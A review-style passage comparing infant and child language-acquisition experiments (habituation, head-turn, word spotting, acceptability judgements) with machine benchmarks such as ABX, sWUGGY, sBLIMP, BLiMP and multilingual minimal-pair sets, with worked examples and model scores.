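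*Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?* (Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues, 2021) argues that the evidence doesn't show that one-month-olds have the categories *b* and *p*. An infant can pass a habituation test just by finding the new sound odd next to the old ones. Some nonhuman animals are also especially sensitive around the voicing delay that separates *b* from *p*, which suggests that the boundary comes from the auditory system and not from English. If infants were learning the boundary, their sensitivity to it should sharpen over the first year, but a meta-analysis of studies with English learners found no evidence that it does. Children's labelling of sounds, which does require categories, is still becoming sharper between the ages of three and seven.

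Infants get worse at distinguishing most foreign vowels by six to eight months and most foreign consonants by 10 to 12 months, while they generally get better at native contrasts. Feldman and colleagues suggest that experience first changes how similar sounds seem to infants, and that children group sounds into categories later, though the researchers don't claim to have ruled out early categories.

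The conditioned head-turn procedure seems to give better evidence for categories, but infants may learn from its rewards which differences to ignore. They learn that when a repeated sound changes, they can turn towards the loudspeaker and see toys light up. Infants who learn this for one contrast also respond correctly to new speakers, as if they already knew that speakers don't matter. But Patricia Kuhl, who ran such experiments, noticed that infants at first also turned when the speaker or pitch changed, then gradually stopped. The same doubt applies when a machine is tested with a classifier that learns from labelled sounds, since the knowledge may come from the test.

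Habituation tests also give clearer evidence when infants react than when they don't. Renewed sucking shows that infants heard a difference, but infants who don't react may have failed to hear it or may have heard it without being interested.

### The ABX test

The ABX test is the machine counterpart of these same-different tests. *fastabx* (2025), which describes software for running it, traces it to match-to-sample experiments, in which a person decides which of two stimuli a third matches. A machine needs no instructions or extra training, because the experimenter measures the distances between its internal representations of three recordings.

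The test starts with two categories that differ in one sound, such as "apa" and "aba". Recordings *a* and *x* come from the first category and *b* from the second. The machine is right if *x* is closer to *a* than to *b*, and a tie counts as half an error. The error rate for the pair of categories is the average over all such triplets:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{N_{\text{wrong}}+\tfrac12\,N_{\text{tied}}}{N_{\text{all}}}$$

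The numerator is the number of triplets in which *x* is closer to *b* than to *a*, plus half the number in which the two distances are equal. The denominator is the total number of triplets. With two recordings in each category, there are four triplets, because either recording in the first category can be *x*, with the other as *a*, and either recording in the second can be *b*. The experimenter then repeats the calculation with *x* from the other category and averages the two results. Guessing gives an error rate of 50%.

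Suppose Anna records each syllable twice. Her two "apa"s are 0.20 apart, her two "aba"s are 0.25 apart, and the invented distances between the syllables are these:

| | First "aba" | Second "aba" |
|---|---|---|
| First "apa" | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Second "apa" | 0.30 | 0.40 |

When the first "apa" is *x*, the other "apa" is 0.20 away, which is closer than the first "aba" (0.35) but farther than the second (0.18), so one of the two comparisons is wrong. When the second "apa" is *x*, both comparisons are correct, which makes one error in four. Taking *x* from the "aba"s also gives one error in four, so the within-speaker error is 25%.

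In the across-speaker version, *x* comes from a different speaker. Ben's "apa" is at distances of 0.50 and 0.45 from Anna's two "apa"s, and 0.42 and 0.60 from her two "aba"s. All the distances are large because the voice has changed. Anna's first "aba" is now closer to Ben's "apa" than either of her "apa"s is, so two of the four comparisons are wrong and the error for this direction is 50%. This representation distinguishes the syllables to some extent, but not well enough to do so when the speaker changes.

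The result also depends on how the experimenter defines distance. A recording becomes a sequence of short frames, each represented by a list of numbers. Suppose the lists have only two numbers, with *x* = (1, 1), *a* = (3, 3) and *b* = (1, 0.5). The straight-line distance from *x* is 2.83 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so the machine wrongly picks *b*. But *a* points in the same direction as *x*, while *b* is 18 degrees off, so the machine correctly picks *a* if distance is based on angles. The better choice depends on whether the size of the numbers carries information about the sound or about something irrelevant, such as loudness.

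Recordings also differ in length. Dynamic time warping stretches them so that similar frames line up, which gives a distance for each matched pair of frames. *The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021* (Nguyen, de Seyssel and colleagues, 2020) averages these distances, while *Newborns' Language Discrimination May Not Reflect Sensitivity to Speech Rhythm* (Famularo, Aboelata and colleagues, 2026) adds them up. If *x* and *a* align in 15 pairs at 0.15 each, and *x* and *b* in 10 pairs at 0.20 each, then *x* is closer to *a* by the average (0.15 against 0.20) but closer to *b* by the sum (2.00 against 2.25). Adding makes longer recordings look further apart, which matters less in the newborn study because its stretches of speech all last one second.

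Much of the within-speaker test requires no learning. Nguyen and colleagues found that a standard hand-designed acoustic description of speech had an error rate of only 11.0% within speakers on clear recordings, but 20.9% across speakers. A neural network that had learned from 6,000 hours of audiobooks had error rates of 3.4% and 4.2%. The across-speaker score is therefore the better evidence of learning. By November 2026, the encoder in *GSLM2* (Higuchi, Fizycki and colleagues, 2026) had reached 2.5% within speakers and 3.1% across them on the benchmark's development recordings.

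These scores don't show that a machine has found the consonants and vowels of English. Dunbar, Bernard and colleagues (2021) point out in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2021* that the neighboring sounds are the same in all three recordings. A machine can therefore distinguish "apa" from "aba" perfectly without treating the *p* in "apa" and the *p* in "ipi" as the same sound.

### Comparing people and machines on the same sounds

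A low error rate doesn't show that a machine hears as people do either. To find out, researchers need human answers to the same items, which *The Perceptimatic English Benchmark for Speech Perception Models* (2020) provides for stimuli from an earlier speech challenge. They also need something finer than right or wrong. *Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Exhibit the Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition?* (2025) uses the difference between the two distances:

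$$\Delta = d(\text{other}, x) - d(\text{target}, x)$$

The target is the recording that matches *x*. A large positive Δ means the item is easy for the machine, a value near zero means it is difficult, and a negative value means the machine made an error. If machines and people perceive speech alike, people should often get items with a small Δ wrong.

*Perceptimatic* (2020) found, surprisingly, that a speech recogniser trained on labelled speech to identify sounds correctly represented them very differently from human listeners. Systems trained without labels and recognisers trained on a different language were closer to people. One possible explanation is that human hearing isn't tuned to classify native sounds as accurately as possible. Another is that the test changed how people listened. The stimuli were fragments cut from running speech, unlike the clean syllables in most perception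 experiments, and people may have attended to them more as noises than as speech. A benchmark could use the human answers as a standard if the first explanation is right, but they would be a poor standard if the second is.

Comparisons with infants are less direct. Famularo and colleagues simulated a 1998 experiment by Thierry Nazzi and colleagues, in which three-day-old French newborns sucked more when speech switched between English and Japanese but not between English and Dutch. The usual explanation is that newborns hear rhythm, which differs more between English and Japanese than between English and Dutch. Famularo and colleagues exposed several models to some French, then ran ABX on whole languages, with 3,000 random triplets for each model and condition. All the models reproduced the newborns' pattern, as did plain acoustic descriptions without a model. The pattern remained when the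 researchers scrambled the order of the speech, which destroys the rhythm.

Newborns may still use rhythm, but the experiment doesn't show that they do. The result is also a problem for a benchmark, because a test that every model passes can't distinguish the models that resemble infants from those that don't.

Famularo and colleagues chose ABX partly because psychologists have no generally accepted computational model of habituation. ABX leaves out memory, attention and boredom, all of which affect how long an infant keeps sucking. It also gives an error rate for each pair of languages, whereas the infant experiment gives a difference between groups. The two measures can rank the contrasts in the same order of difficulty, but there is no way to convert an increase in sucking into an error rate.

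### Does it sound like a word?

Peter Jusczyk and colleagues (1993) measured what infants prefer to hear. They played speech from one side for as long as the infant kept looking that way, so looking time measured listening time. American nine-month-olds listened longer to lists of English words than Dutch words, and Dutch infants did the reverse. Six-month-olds showed no preference. English and Dutch words have similar stress patterns but allow different sounds and sequences of sounds, so the older infants had apparently learned some phonotactics, the rules for which sounds can follow which.

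Six-month-olds did prefer English to Norwegian, which has a noticeably different melody. Mattys, Jusczyk and colleagues (1999) seem to rely on this result when they state that infants recognise the characteristics of typical native words by six months. The age at which infants "know native words" therefore depends on the foreign language in the test.

A preference for native words reveals more than renewed sucking does, because it requires infants to hear a difference and to have learned which kind of word is familiar. The direction of the preference needs careful interpretation, since habituated infants respond to what is new, while these infants chose what was familiar. Accepting either direction after seeing the results makes a false positive more likely.

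For machines, Dupoux refers to a model by the linguists Bruce Hayes and Colin Wilson (2008), which assigns probabilities to possible words. It learns a set of constraints, such as "no *b* before *n* at the start of a word", and a weight *w* for each. If *C* is the number of times a word *x* breaks a constraint, then

$$P(x)=\frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(-\sum_i w_i\,C_i(x)\Big)$$

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the constraint against *bn* has a weight of 4. The invented word "blick" breaks no constraint and "bnick" breaks this one, so "blick" is *e*⁴, or about 55, times as probable. Neither is an English word, but English speakers accept the first as a possible word and reject the second. Hayes and Wilson trained the model on the consonants that begin English words, and its scores agreed closely with the judgements of schoolchildren in an earlier study of invented words.

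The infant and machine versions of the test overlap only in part. Nine-month-olds heard lists of real words, which differ in many ways at once, and researchers averaged the infants' listening times. Hayes and Wilson's model took as input symbols for consonants and vowels already identified, so it did not have to pick them out of speech, which is what makes the infants' achievement impressive.

### Finding a word in running speech

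In the word-spotting experiment that Dupoux cites, by Jusczyk, Derek Houston and Mary Newsome (1999), infants aged seven and a half months heard two words repeatedly, such as "kingdom" and "hamlet", and then heard short passages, some of which contained those words. They listened longer to the passages with the familiar words, so they must have recognised the words' sounds in fluent speech. They failed with words like "guitar", which are stressed on the second syllable, but infants of ten and a half months succeeded. The younger infants seem to have treated a stressed syllable as the start of a word, which is a good guess in English but wrong for "guitar".

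Houston, Jusczyk and colleagues (2000), in *Cross-language word segmentation by 9-month-olds*, repeated the test with Dutch words and passages. English-learning infants found the words as well as Dutch infants did. The English-learning infants can't have relied on knowing the other words in the passage. They more likely relied on the stress pattern that most words in both languages share. The result also shows that word spotting doesn't require knowing what the words mean.

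Dupoux's machine equivalent is spoken search, in which a system receives a recording of a word and looks for that word in a collection of speech. In a related test by Higuchi and colleagues, an encoder takes one recording of a word and ranks all the other recorded words by similarity. The score is high if other recordings of the same word come near the top. For instance, if there are two matches and they rank first and third, the score is the average of 1/1 and 2/3, or 0.83. The encoder scored 69.6%, where chance is 0.56%. But the experimenters had already cut the speech at the word boundaries, so the encoder had to recognise words despite differences in pronunciation without having to find where they began, which is what the "guitar" test measures in infants.

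Scores also depend on which layer of the network is tested. The encoder did best on words with its seventh layer and on ABX with its tenth. Engineers can reasonably report the best layer for each test, but the resulting scores don't describe a single learner taking both tests.

Dupoux notes that some models that do look for word boundaries find words well in error-free phoneme transcriptions but fail completely on recordings. Their mistakes are still useful for comparing models with infants. A simple model may join words that often occur together, so that "read it" becomes "readit". Céline Ngon and colleagues (2013) ran such a model on speech addressed to children, picked out frequent and rare mistakes, and played them to 11-month-olds. The infants preferred the frequent ones and didn't distinguish them from real words of the same frequency. This is better evidence of similarity than a matching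 success rate, because the model predicted an error that nobody would have taught an infant to make.

### The Zero Resource Speech Benchmark 2021

For speech, the benchmark closest to Dupoux's is by Nguyen and colleagues, who include Dupoux himself. Its four tests are for systems that learn from recordings without text or labels. Such systems usually derive their own units of sound, then learn to predict sequences of them as a language model predicts words. Their overall success at prediction can't be compared, because the number and fineness of the units may differ between systems. Having each system choose between two recordings avoids this problem.

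ABX tests whether the system can tell speech sounds apart. In sWUGGY, the system should assign a higher probability to a real word than to a matched nonword. In sBLIMP, it should assign a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, using spoken pairs based on the written collection BLiMP. In sSIMI, the distances between the system's representations of words should match people's ratings of how similar or related the words are in meaning. The sSIMI score is a rank correlation multiplied by 100.

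| Test | Example | Test items | Chance | Speech system | Phoneme model | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABX (errors) | "apa", "aba", "apa" | Triplets from audiobooks | 50% | 6.7% within speakers, 8.4% across | – | – |
| sWUGGY | "brick" / "blick" | 20,000 pairs | 50% | 75.5% | 97.7% | 96.3% |
| sBLIMP | "dogs eat meat" / "dogs eats meat" | 63,000 pairs | 50% | 56.2% | 66.9% | 82.1% |
| sSIMI | "abduct" and "kidnap", rated 8.63 out of 10 | 9,744 pairs in synthetic speech, 3,753 in natural speech | 0 | 5.2 synthetic, 1.8 natural | 12.2 synthetic, 20.2 natural | 33.2 synthetic, 27.8 natural |

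The speech system, the strongest of the four baselines that Nguyen and colleagues built, uses 50 invented units. The phoneme model learned from phonetic transcriptions of the same recordings, and RoBERTa learned from about 3,000 times as much text. The phoneme model's near-perfect sWUGGY score suggests that the speech system's main difficulty with words was turning sound into units. For sentences, more data helps more than better units do.

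Nguyen and colleagues tried to prevent systems from scoring well on sWUGGY by simple counting. They chose the nonwords so that the frequencies of single phonemes and of pairs of phonemes would favor the real word in about half the items. Their first version was balanced overall, but short and frequent words were still easier to pick out by counting, so they balanced each range of length and frequency separately. As a result, sWUGGY tests something quite different from what Hayes and Wilson modeled. A system has to distinguish "blick" from actual words, even though it is an excellent possible word. None of the four tests measures whether a system rates "blick" above "bnick", although infants show a related sensitivity at nine months.

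The sSIMI scores are hard to interpret, and differences of a few points mean little. In the 2021 challenge, Dunbar and colleagues included a baseline with random representations, which scored 0.2 on the synthetic test words but 6.4 on the natural ones, above the trained speech system's 1.8.

Higuchi and colleagues replaced sSIMI with stories that have a right and a wrong ending. For the other two pair tests, they give scores for many recent systems:

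| System | Learned from | Way of answering | sWUGGY | sBLIMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyllableLM (2025) | 60,000 hours of speech | Probability | 72.2% | 63.7% |
| LST (2026) | Speech and text | Probability | 72.8% | 59.0% |
| GSLM2, small (2026) | 600 hours of speech | Probability | 71.5% | 59.8% |
| GSLM2, large (2026) | 6 million hours of speech | Probability | 80.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | Speech and text | Choosing A or B | 84.0% | 81.5% |
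| Gemini 3.5 Flash (2026) | Speech and text | Choosing A or B | 86.2% | 88.1% |
| GPT-Realtime-2 (2026) | Speech and text | Choosing A or B | 83.5% | 91.0% |

The GSLM2 scores for sWUGGY aren't comparable with the 75.5% in the earlier table, because they also cover words that don't appear in the LibriSpeech training recordings, and those words are harder.

The small GSLM2 is the most interesting of these for the study of infants. Dupoux estimates that adults address 700 to 4,000 hours of speech to a child by age four. The small model learned from 600 hours, and the encoder that supplied its units from 960, so its total exposure falls within that range. It recognizes many words but scores only about ten points above chance on grammar. A fair comparison with children would need their scores on the same pairs and would have to account for the difference between audiobooks and conversation with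 a parent.

The scoring method also affects the results. GSLM2 represents speech as six parallel streams of units, and Higuchi and colleagues scored one version of it in two ways. Counting only the points where a unit changes gave 76.3% on sWUGGY and 67.2% on sBLIMP. Including repeated units lowered these scores to 66.7% and 56.3%. This drop of about ten points is larger than the differences between most of the speech-only systems. Repetition largely reflects how long a sound lasts, which probably obscured the contrast under test.

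### Contrasts that nobody can hear

A valid written sentence pair can become invalid when read aloud. The French verb forms "aurais" and "aurait" ("would have", with different subjects) are spelled differently but sound the same. A pair that contrasts them is a good test of agreement in writing, but the two sentences sound identical when spoken, so even a perfect listener can only guess which is correct.

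Higuchi and colleagues faced this problem when they made French and German versions of sBLIMP. They asked a language model, Llama 3.1 405B, to act as an expert in phonetics and identify pairs whose contrast isn't audible. Native speakers then checked 50 pairs in each language. The filtering left 1,464 French pairs and 2,249 German ones. A text model scored 95.0% on the French pairs and 88.9% on the German ones, while GSLM2, trained on the same amount of speech, scored 69.4% and 72.3%. Much of the gap may be due to the noisy parliamentary recordings GSLM2 learned from. Some could also come from inaudible pairs the filter missed. Playing the pairs to native speakers would show how many there are.

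The English pairs have the opposite problem, a difference that is audible but irrelevant. The program that produced the speech for sBLIMP read some words, such as "WHO" in certain ungrammatical sentences, letter by letter because they were in capitals. A system could reject those sentences without knowing any grammar. Higuchi and colleagues discovered this when they gave a text model automatic transcripts of the recordings. Its score rose from 66.8% on the original text to 71.0% on the transcripts, although transcription errors should have lowered it.

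This casts doubt on one of their more striking results. Trained on 60,000 hours of speech, GSLM2 scored 71.8% on sBLIMP, slightly above the 71.5% of a text model trained on transcripts of the same audiobooks. They also tested both models on a spoken version of LongTail-Swap, which groups its sentences in sets of four. For example, "The strategist analyzes" and "The strategists analyze" are correct, and swapping the nouns gives the incorrect "The strategists analyzes" and "The strategist analyze". Every word occurs equally often in correct and incorrect sentences, so a model can't identify the correct ones by detecting an oddly pronounced word. On these agreement items, the text model scored 85.4% and GSLM2 scored 69.9%.

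## Sentence acceptability in adults, children and language models

Linguists provide the answer key for test sets like sBLIMP. They mark "dogs eats meat" as wrong, and a model that scores it above the grammatical version loses a point. The key is only as reliable as the linguists' judgements, which depend on how a sentence sounds to a speaker.

### How a sentence sounds and whether the rules allow it

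Sprouse, Schütze and Almeida (2013), in *A comparison of informal and formal acceptability judgments using a random sample*, describe acceptability as a native speaker's involuntary perception that a sentence sounds good or bad. Grammaticality, which is whether the rules of the language allow the sentence, is one of several causes of that perception. Strictly, therefore, nobody can give a "grammaticality judgement", although linguists often use the term.

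Speakers can accept ungrammatical sentences and reject grammatical ones. *Acceptable Ungrammatical Sentences, Unacceptable Grammatical Sentences* (Leivada and Westergaard, 2020) gives examples of both. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is grammatical in English. "Dog" can be a verb meaning to follow someone persistently, so the sentence means that dogs which other dogs follow also follow dogs. It has the same structure as "Cats dogs chase love fish". Speakers still reject the "dogs" sentence, probably because the mind tends to give less attention to an item that keeps repeating.

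"More people have been to Russia than I have" has the opposite problem, because it gets high ratings in experiments but is ungrammatical. The opening compares two numbers of people, but "than I have" doesn't supply a second group to count. If a model scored the dogs sentence high and the Russia sentence low, its scores would match the grammar but not the judgments of most English speakers.

### Four ways to ask an adult

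| Method | What the participant does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Says whether a sentence is acceptable | Gives no degrees |
| Rating scale | Gives a sentence a number, often from 1 to 7 | People use the numbers differently |
| Forced choice | Picks the better of two sentences | Doesn't show how much better it is, or whether either is good |
| Magnitude estimation | Gives a sentence a number in proportion to a reference sentence | Assumes that people can judge ratios of acceptability |

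People use rating scales differently, but researchers can largely correct for this by converting each rating to a *z*-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above or below that person's average. For example, if Ana's ratings average 5 with a standard deviation of 1, and Ben's average 3 with a standard deviation of 2, a 6 from Ana and a 5 from Ben both become +1.

Magnitude estimation comes from psychophysics, which studies how sensations such as brightness depend on physical stimuli. The experimenter might assign 100 to a reference sentence, and a participant who finds another sentence twice as good gives it 200. The method was attractive because people could make distinctions as fine as they liked on a scale with no upper limit. But a ratio needs a zero point, and it is hard to say what zero acceptability would be. Schütze writes in *The empirical base of linguistics* (2019) that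 later work refuted most or all of the method's supposed advantages over ordinary rating scales.

### Do linguists' own judgements hold up?

Most published judgements are informal. A linguist typically thinks of an example, decides how it sounds and perhaps asks a few colleagues, without using any of these methods. Critics have complained for decades that this must let many false contrasts into the literature.

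Sprouse and Almeida (2012), in *Assessing the reliability of textbook data in syntax*, tested all 469 distinct judgements about American English in David Adger's textbook *Core Syntax*. They used magnitude estimation and yes/no questions with 440 people who weren't linguists. At least 98% of the judgements replicated. Some of the remaining 2% may reflect real differences that the experiment missed rather than mistakes by the linguists.

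Textbooks mostly contain clear cases, so Sprouse and colleagues turned to *Linguistic Inquiry*, a leading journal in which syntacticians argue over newer and subtler examples. They had undergraduates with little training in linguistics do the first count of examples, so that their own theoretical preferences couldn't affect the selection. The researchers then drew sentences at random from those marked as bad in the journal, matched each with an acceptable control and wrote eight versions of each type. They tested 298 of about 1,743 judgements from 2001 to 2010 on 936 people, using magnitude estimation, a seven-point scale and forced choice.

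Three tasks and five statistical analyses gave 15 estimates of how often the experiments agreed with the journal's judgements, ranging from 85% to 99%. The researchers settled on 95%, with a margin of error of five to six points. Dupoux cites this 2013 paper for a figure of 97% for textbook judgements, but the paper's 95% rate is for the journal, and the separate textbook study found a rate of at least 98%.

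Both rates are reassuring, but only about the kind of example they cover, which the researchers estimate makes up 48% of the journal's English data. Neither study tested the 23% that concerns what a sentence can mean or the 15% that concerns whether two phrases can refer to the same person. They also didn't test other languages. Linzen and Oseki (2018), in *The reliability of acceptability judgments across languages*, point out that the whole debate had until then been about English.

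Agreement about which sentence is better is also weak evidence of how much better it is. Mahowald and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2016, and FORRT's atlas of replications lists theirs as a success. They too found that published contrasts range continuously from very large to small or nonexistent. A benchmark that takes its sentence pairs from the literature will therefore have a mostly correct answer key, but it will give obvious and faint contrasts equal weight.

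### Asking a two-year-old

Roger Brown and Ursula Bellugi reported an early attempt to get acceptability judgments from children in 1964. They asked a two-and-a-half-year-old which was right, "two shoes" or "two shoe", and the child answered "Pop goes the weasel!"

Holobow (1984), a thesis on what young children notice about language, describes how Lila Gleitman, Henry Gleitman and Elizabeth Shipley got further in 1972 by turning the task into a game. The experimenter read short commands to a child's mother, who called each one "good" or "silly", repeated the good ones and fixed the silly ones. Then the child took over the mother's part. Three girls aged 26 to 30 months played, and each called these shares of the commands "good":

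| Command | Example | First girl | Second girl | Third girl |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal order | "Find the cup" | 92% | 80% | 80% |
| Normal order, no article | "Shut door" | 100% | 82% | 58% |
| Reversed order | "Cup the find" | 75% | 50% | 58% |

The girls called reversed commands silly significantly more often than normal ones, so word order had some effect. But they called at least half of the reversed commands good. On average, they called full commands good 84% of the time in normal order and 61% of the time in reverse. Their corrections suggest that they were attending to something other than word order, since 16 of the 19 changed the command's meaning and not just its order. For example, "Iron up the pick" became "Iron the clothes".

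Jill and Peter de Villiers followed this up in the same year with children aged two years four months to three years nine months. One hand puppet said things "all the wrong way round", and the child used a teacher puppet to say whether each command was right or wrong. The researchers added commands that were in the correct order but made no sense, such as "Drink the chair". The children with the least advanced speech rejected the nonsense but couldn't tell reversed commands from normal ones. Only those with the most advanced speech made many correct judgements about word order.

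We would expect this if young children judge a command by whether they can make sense of it. They can work out that "Book the read" means "Read the book", but a command to drink a chair makes no sense because nobody can do it.

Even the modest result with word order is fragile. Holobow tried the mother-and-child game with ten children aged from one year eleven months to two years ten months. Four made no judgements and three made only one or two. The other three judged 9, 14 and 22 of the 40 commands, and only one child said "good". Of the commands these three called silly, 67%, 50% and 64% were ungrammatical. But 53% of all the commands on the list were ungrammatical, or 65% if commands like "Read book" are counted as ungrammatical, so the children did little or no better than if they had called commands silly at random. Some of the mothers also made mistakes, most often by accepting "Drinks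 your milk".

Older children do much better. Hakes, Evans and Tunmer (1980) used a toy elephant that sometimes said things the wrong way round. Children of five and over were almost always right about reversed sentences, while four-year-olds were right about 65% of the time and still seemed to judge by content. Holobow suspected that the task underestimated the four-year-olds, and results do vary a good deal with the procedure. When John Bohannon asked children which of two dolls would have said a normal or a scrambled sentence, only 22% of kindergarteners (average age nearly six) could do it.

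A child's answer that is wrong by adult standards may accurately report the child's own grammar. Stan Kuczaj had puppets say verb forms such as "eated" to children aged three to eight. The youngest accepted them 77% of the time and the oldest 19%. Many young children say "eated" themselves, so scoring their answers by adult grammar penalizes them for describing their own language correctly.

A child who judges sentences poorly may still show knowledge of the rule in other tasks. De Villiers and De Villiers (1974), in *Competence and performance in child language*, compared four abilities that depend on the same word-order rule: producing, understanding, judging and correcting sentences. The abilities appeared at very different times, and children had all four only at four or five. Dupoux's table of tasks puts acceptability judgements at two years, but only a few children will do the task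 at that age, and a benchmark could not get usable scores on word order until two or three years later.

### From edited Wikipedia sentences to BLiMP

Researchers began testing neural networks on subject-verb agreement in 2016, when Tal Linzen and colleagues took sentences from Wikipedia and changed the number of the verb. The networks of the time did poorly when other nouns came between the subject and the verb. Rebecca Marvin and Linzen (2018) generated their sentences with a small artificial grammar. This let them control the difficulty and add other constructions, but their vocabulary had fewer than 200 items.

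The Corpus of Linguistic Acceptability (CoLA, 2019) contains about 10,000 single sentences from linguistics papers and books, each labelled acceptable or unacceptable. There is no agreed way to convert a language model's probability for a sentence into a yes-or-no judgment, so researchers first had to train a classifier on labelled examples. Some of the knowledge measured may therefore have been learned from those examples, just as infants may learn during the head-turn procedure.

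Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2020) returned to sentence pairs in *BLiMP*. They wrote 67 templates and used a program to generate 1,000 pairs from each. One template yields "The truck has clearly tipped over" and "The truck has ever tipped over". "Ever" is a negative polarity item, a word that needs something like a negation earlier in the sentence. The program picks the nouns and verbs from a vocabulary of more than 3,000 entries, labelled to show which verbs can go with which subjects and objects. It uses the same choices in both sentences, so they match in length and differ in at most one vocabulary item.

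Some of the sentences are odd, such as "Sam ran around some glaciers", but the other sentence in the pair is equally odd. As in sBLIMP, the model should assign the acceptable sentence the higher probability, and chance accuracy is 50%.

Warstadt and colleagues tested a 5-gram model (which predicts each word from the previous four), an LSTM (an older type of neural network) and GPT-2. The last column shows how often a single person chose the intended sentence.

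| Phenomenon | Unacceptable example | 5-gram | LSTM | GPT-2 | One person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexive agreement | "Many girls insulted herself" | 47.9% | 91.7% | 99.6% | 97.5% |
| Determiner and noun | "Rachelle had bought that chairs" | 70.0% | 85.4% | 93.3% | 92.2% |
| Subject and verb | "These casseroles disgusts Kayla" | 60.3% | 80.1% | 89.0% | 90.9% |
| Negative polarity items | "The truck has ever tipped over" | 45.5% | 51.7% | 78.9% | 88.1% |
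| Quantifiers | "No boy knew at most six guys" | 53.5% | 64.5% | 71.3% | 86.6% |
| Islands | "Which is John fixing bikes?" | 57.2% | 46.6% | 70.6% | 84.9% |
| All 12 phenomena | | 61.2% | 69.8% | 81.5% | 88.6% |

Islands are parts of a sentence that a question word can't move out of. For example, English allows "Which bikes is John fixing?" but not "Which is John fixing bikes?" The LSTM did well on agreement but no better than chance on islands, so its overall score of about 70% doesn't reflect its performance on either. GPT-2 already beat individual people on two of the types of agreement in the table.

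GPT-Realtime-2's 91.0% on the spoken version, sBLIMP, is above the overall figure for people, although the people judged written sentences.

Such a set can also trace a learning curve. Bonnasse-Gahot and Pallier (2026), in *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations*, tested OLMo-2 7B at ten points in its training, between one billion and about four trillion tokens. Its scores on BLiMP and Zorro rose abruptly over the same stretch of training. Zorro has 2,000 pairs for each construction and uses only words that a six-year-old should know. This removes vocabulary as an obstacle to giving children the same items, though they must still be old enough to judge sentences by their form.

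### Building pairs in other languages

Writing templates requires a linguist who speaks the language and a carefully labelled vocabulary, so some researchers collect existing examples instead. The Japanese set JBLiMP takes its examples from journal articles. It has only 331 pairs, but they cover subtle points that a template writer might never think of. *Copy First, Translate Later* (2026) reports that JBLiMP's developers recorded model scores as low as 17% on one kind of construction. A model that lacked the relevant knowledge would score about 50%, so a score of 17% means that something in the sentences, perhaps a rare word or an unusual order, reliably pushes the model towards the wrong sentence.

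Test sentences can also come from real text. *RuBLiMP* (Taktasheva, Bazhukov and colleagues, 2024) uses Russian sentences from Wikipedia, news and books. A program analysed the grammar of each sentence, and rules written by linguists then introduced one error, such as a wrong case ending. The resulting 45,000 pairs are far more varied than pairs built from templates. The sentences for syntax alone contain 57,900 different word forms, compared with 126 in an earlier template-based Russian set.

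But models may have been trained on the real sentences and could favor the original versions from memory. Taktasheva and colleagues therefore looked at the least probable words in each original sentence, because a model should give low probability to few words in a sentence it was trained on. They kept only sentences that none of 25 models appeared to have been trained on.

*MultiBLiMP 1.0* (Jumelet, Weissweiler and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to 101 languages and more than 128,000 pairs. Its program finds a subject and its verb in a treebank, which is a collection of sentences with the grammar already marked. It then looks up another form of the verb in a table of word forms and swaps it in, so that "The boys walk" becomes "The boys walks".

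The danger is that the altered sentence may be perfectly good. Turkish has plural verb forms, but speakers may use a singular verb with a plural subject and usually do. To detect such cases, Jumelet and colleagues counted how often subject and verb match in the treebanks:

$$P(\text{verb is plural} \mid \text{subject is plural, word order})$$

When the subject comes first, this probability is 0.989 in Dutch and 0.161 in Turkish. A Turkish pair with a plural subject would therefore penalise a model for preferring the more common of two correct sentences. With a singular subject, however, the Turkish verb is singular 97.5% of the time, so agreement can be strict in only one direction.

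The price of covering so many languages is that the set tests only agreement of verbs and participles with their subjects. That has become easy. These are some of the scores on MultiBLiMP given in *BLiMPPI* (2026), a collection of pairs for polarity items:

| Language | Goldfish (small, one language) | OLMo 32B | Gemma 27B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icelandic | 98.4% | 79.7% | 96.0% | 91.0% |
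| Armenian | 98.4% | 86.9% | 97.9% | 98.4% |
| Greek | 98.8% | 96.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Slovak | 95.2% | 77.2% | 95.7% | 91.8% |
| Urdu | 96.4% | 96.5% | 97.5% | 97.5% |

The Goldfish models have only 125 million parameters, yet they do about as well as Gemma and better than Llama in Icelandic and Slovak. Jumelet and colleagues found that a model's scores depend strongly on its size and on how much text in the language it was trained on. They also found that the later training that turns a model into an assistant can make its grammar worse.

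In these five languages, average scores are 9 to 20 points lower on polarity items than on agreement. The Icelandic figure is based on only 47 pairs, but OLMo's score in Icelandic falls from 79.7% to 55.3%.

Popa and colleagues' Romanian set from November 2026, BLiMP-RO, covers 50 phenomena, including some that tests of agreement alone can miss. Several don't exist in English. For example, "Nobody came" is literally "nobody not has come" in Romanian, and leaving out the "not" is an error. Popa and colleagues wrote about ten sentence pairs by hand for each phenomenon, then had Claude Opus 5.5 generate more from examples. After Romanian speakers checked the pairs, the set had 493 handwritten pairs and 5,942 generated ones.

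| Model | Hand-written pairs | Generated pairs | Romanian part of MultiBLiMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERT (Romanian only) | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| RoGPT2 (Romanian only) | 90% | 94% | 95% |
| EuroLLM-9B (multilingual) | 82% | 91% | 96% |
| Salamandra-7B (multilingual) | 82% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-BERT, trained on 10 million words of children's video captions | 77% | 74% | 71% |
| Three-word sequences from the same captions | 61% | 58% | 58% |

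EuroLLM is two points behind RoBERT on agreement and ten points behind it on the hand-written pairs, where people scored 96%, 14 points above EuroLLM. All four large pretrained models do better on the generated pairs than on the hand-written ones, possibly because a language model tends to write typical sentences that other language models can easily predict. Generating pairs takes little work, but it may make the test less informative by removing some of its difficulty.

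### What right-or-wrong scoring loses

In 20 of the hand-written Romanian pairs, both sentences are grammatical but one is more natural. People chose the more natural one 97% of the time, which is as high as their score on pairs with an ungrammatical sentence. Forced choice can't distinguish a mild preference that everybody shares from a serious error, and neither can a score that counts only which sentence has the higher probability.

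Héctor Vázquez Martínez proposed the Acceptability Delta Criterion in 2021 to take the size of the difference into account. It compares the gap between people's ratings of the two sentences with the gap between the model's scores, after converting both to standard deviations. The model passes a pair only if it prefers the same sentence as people do and the gaps are similar:

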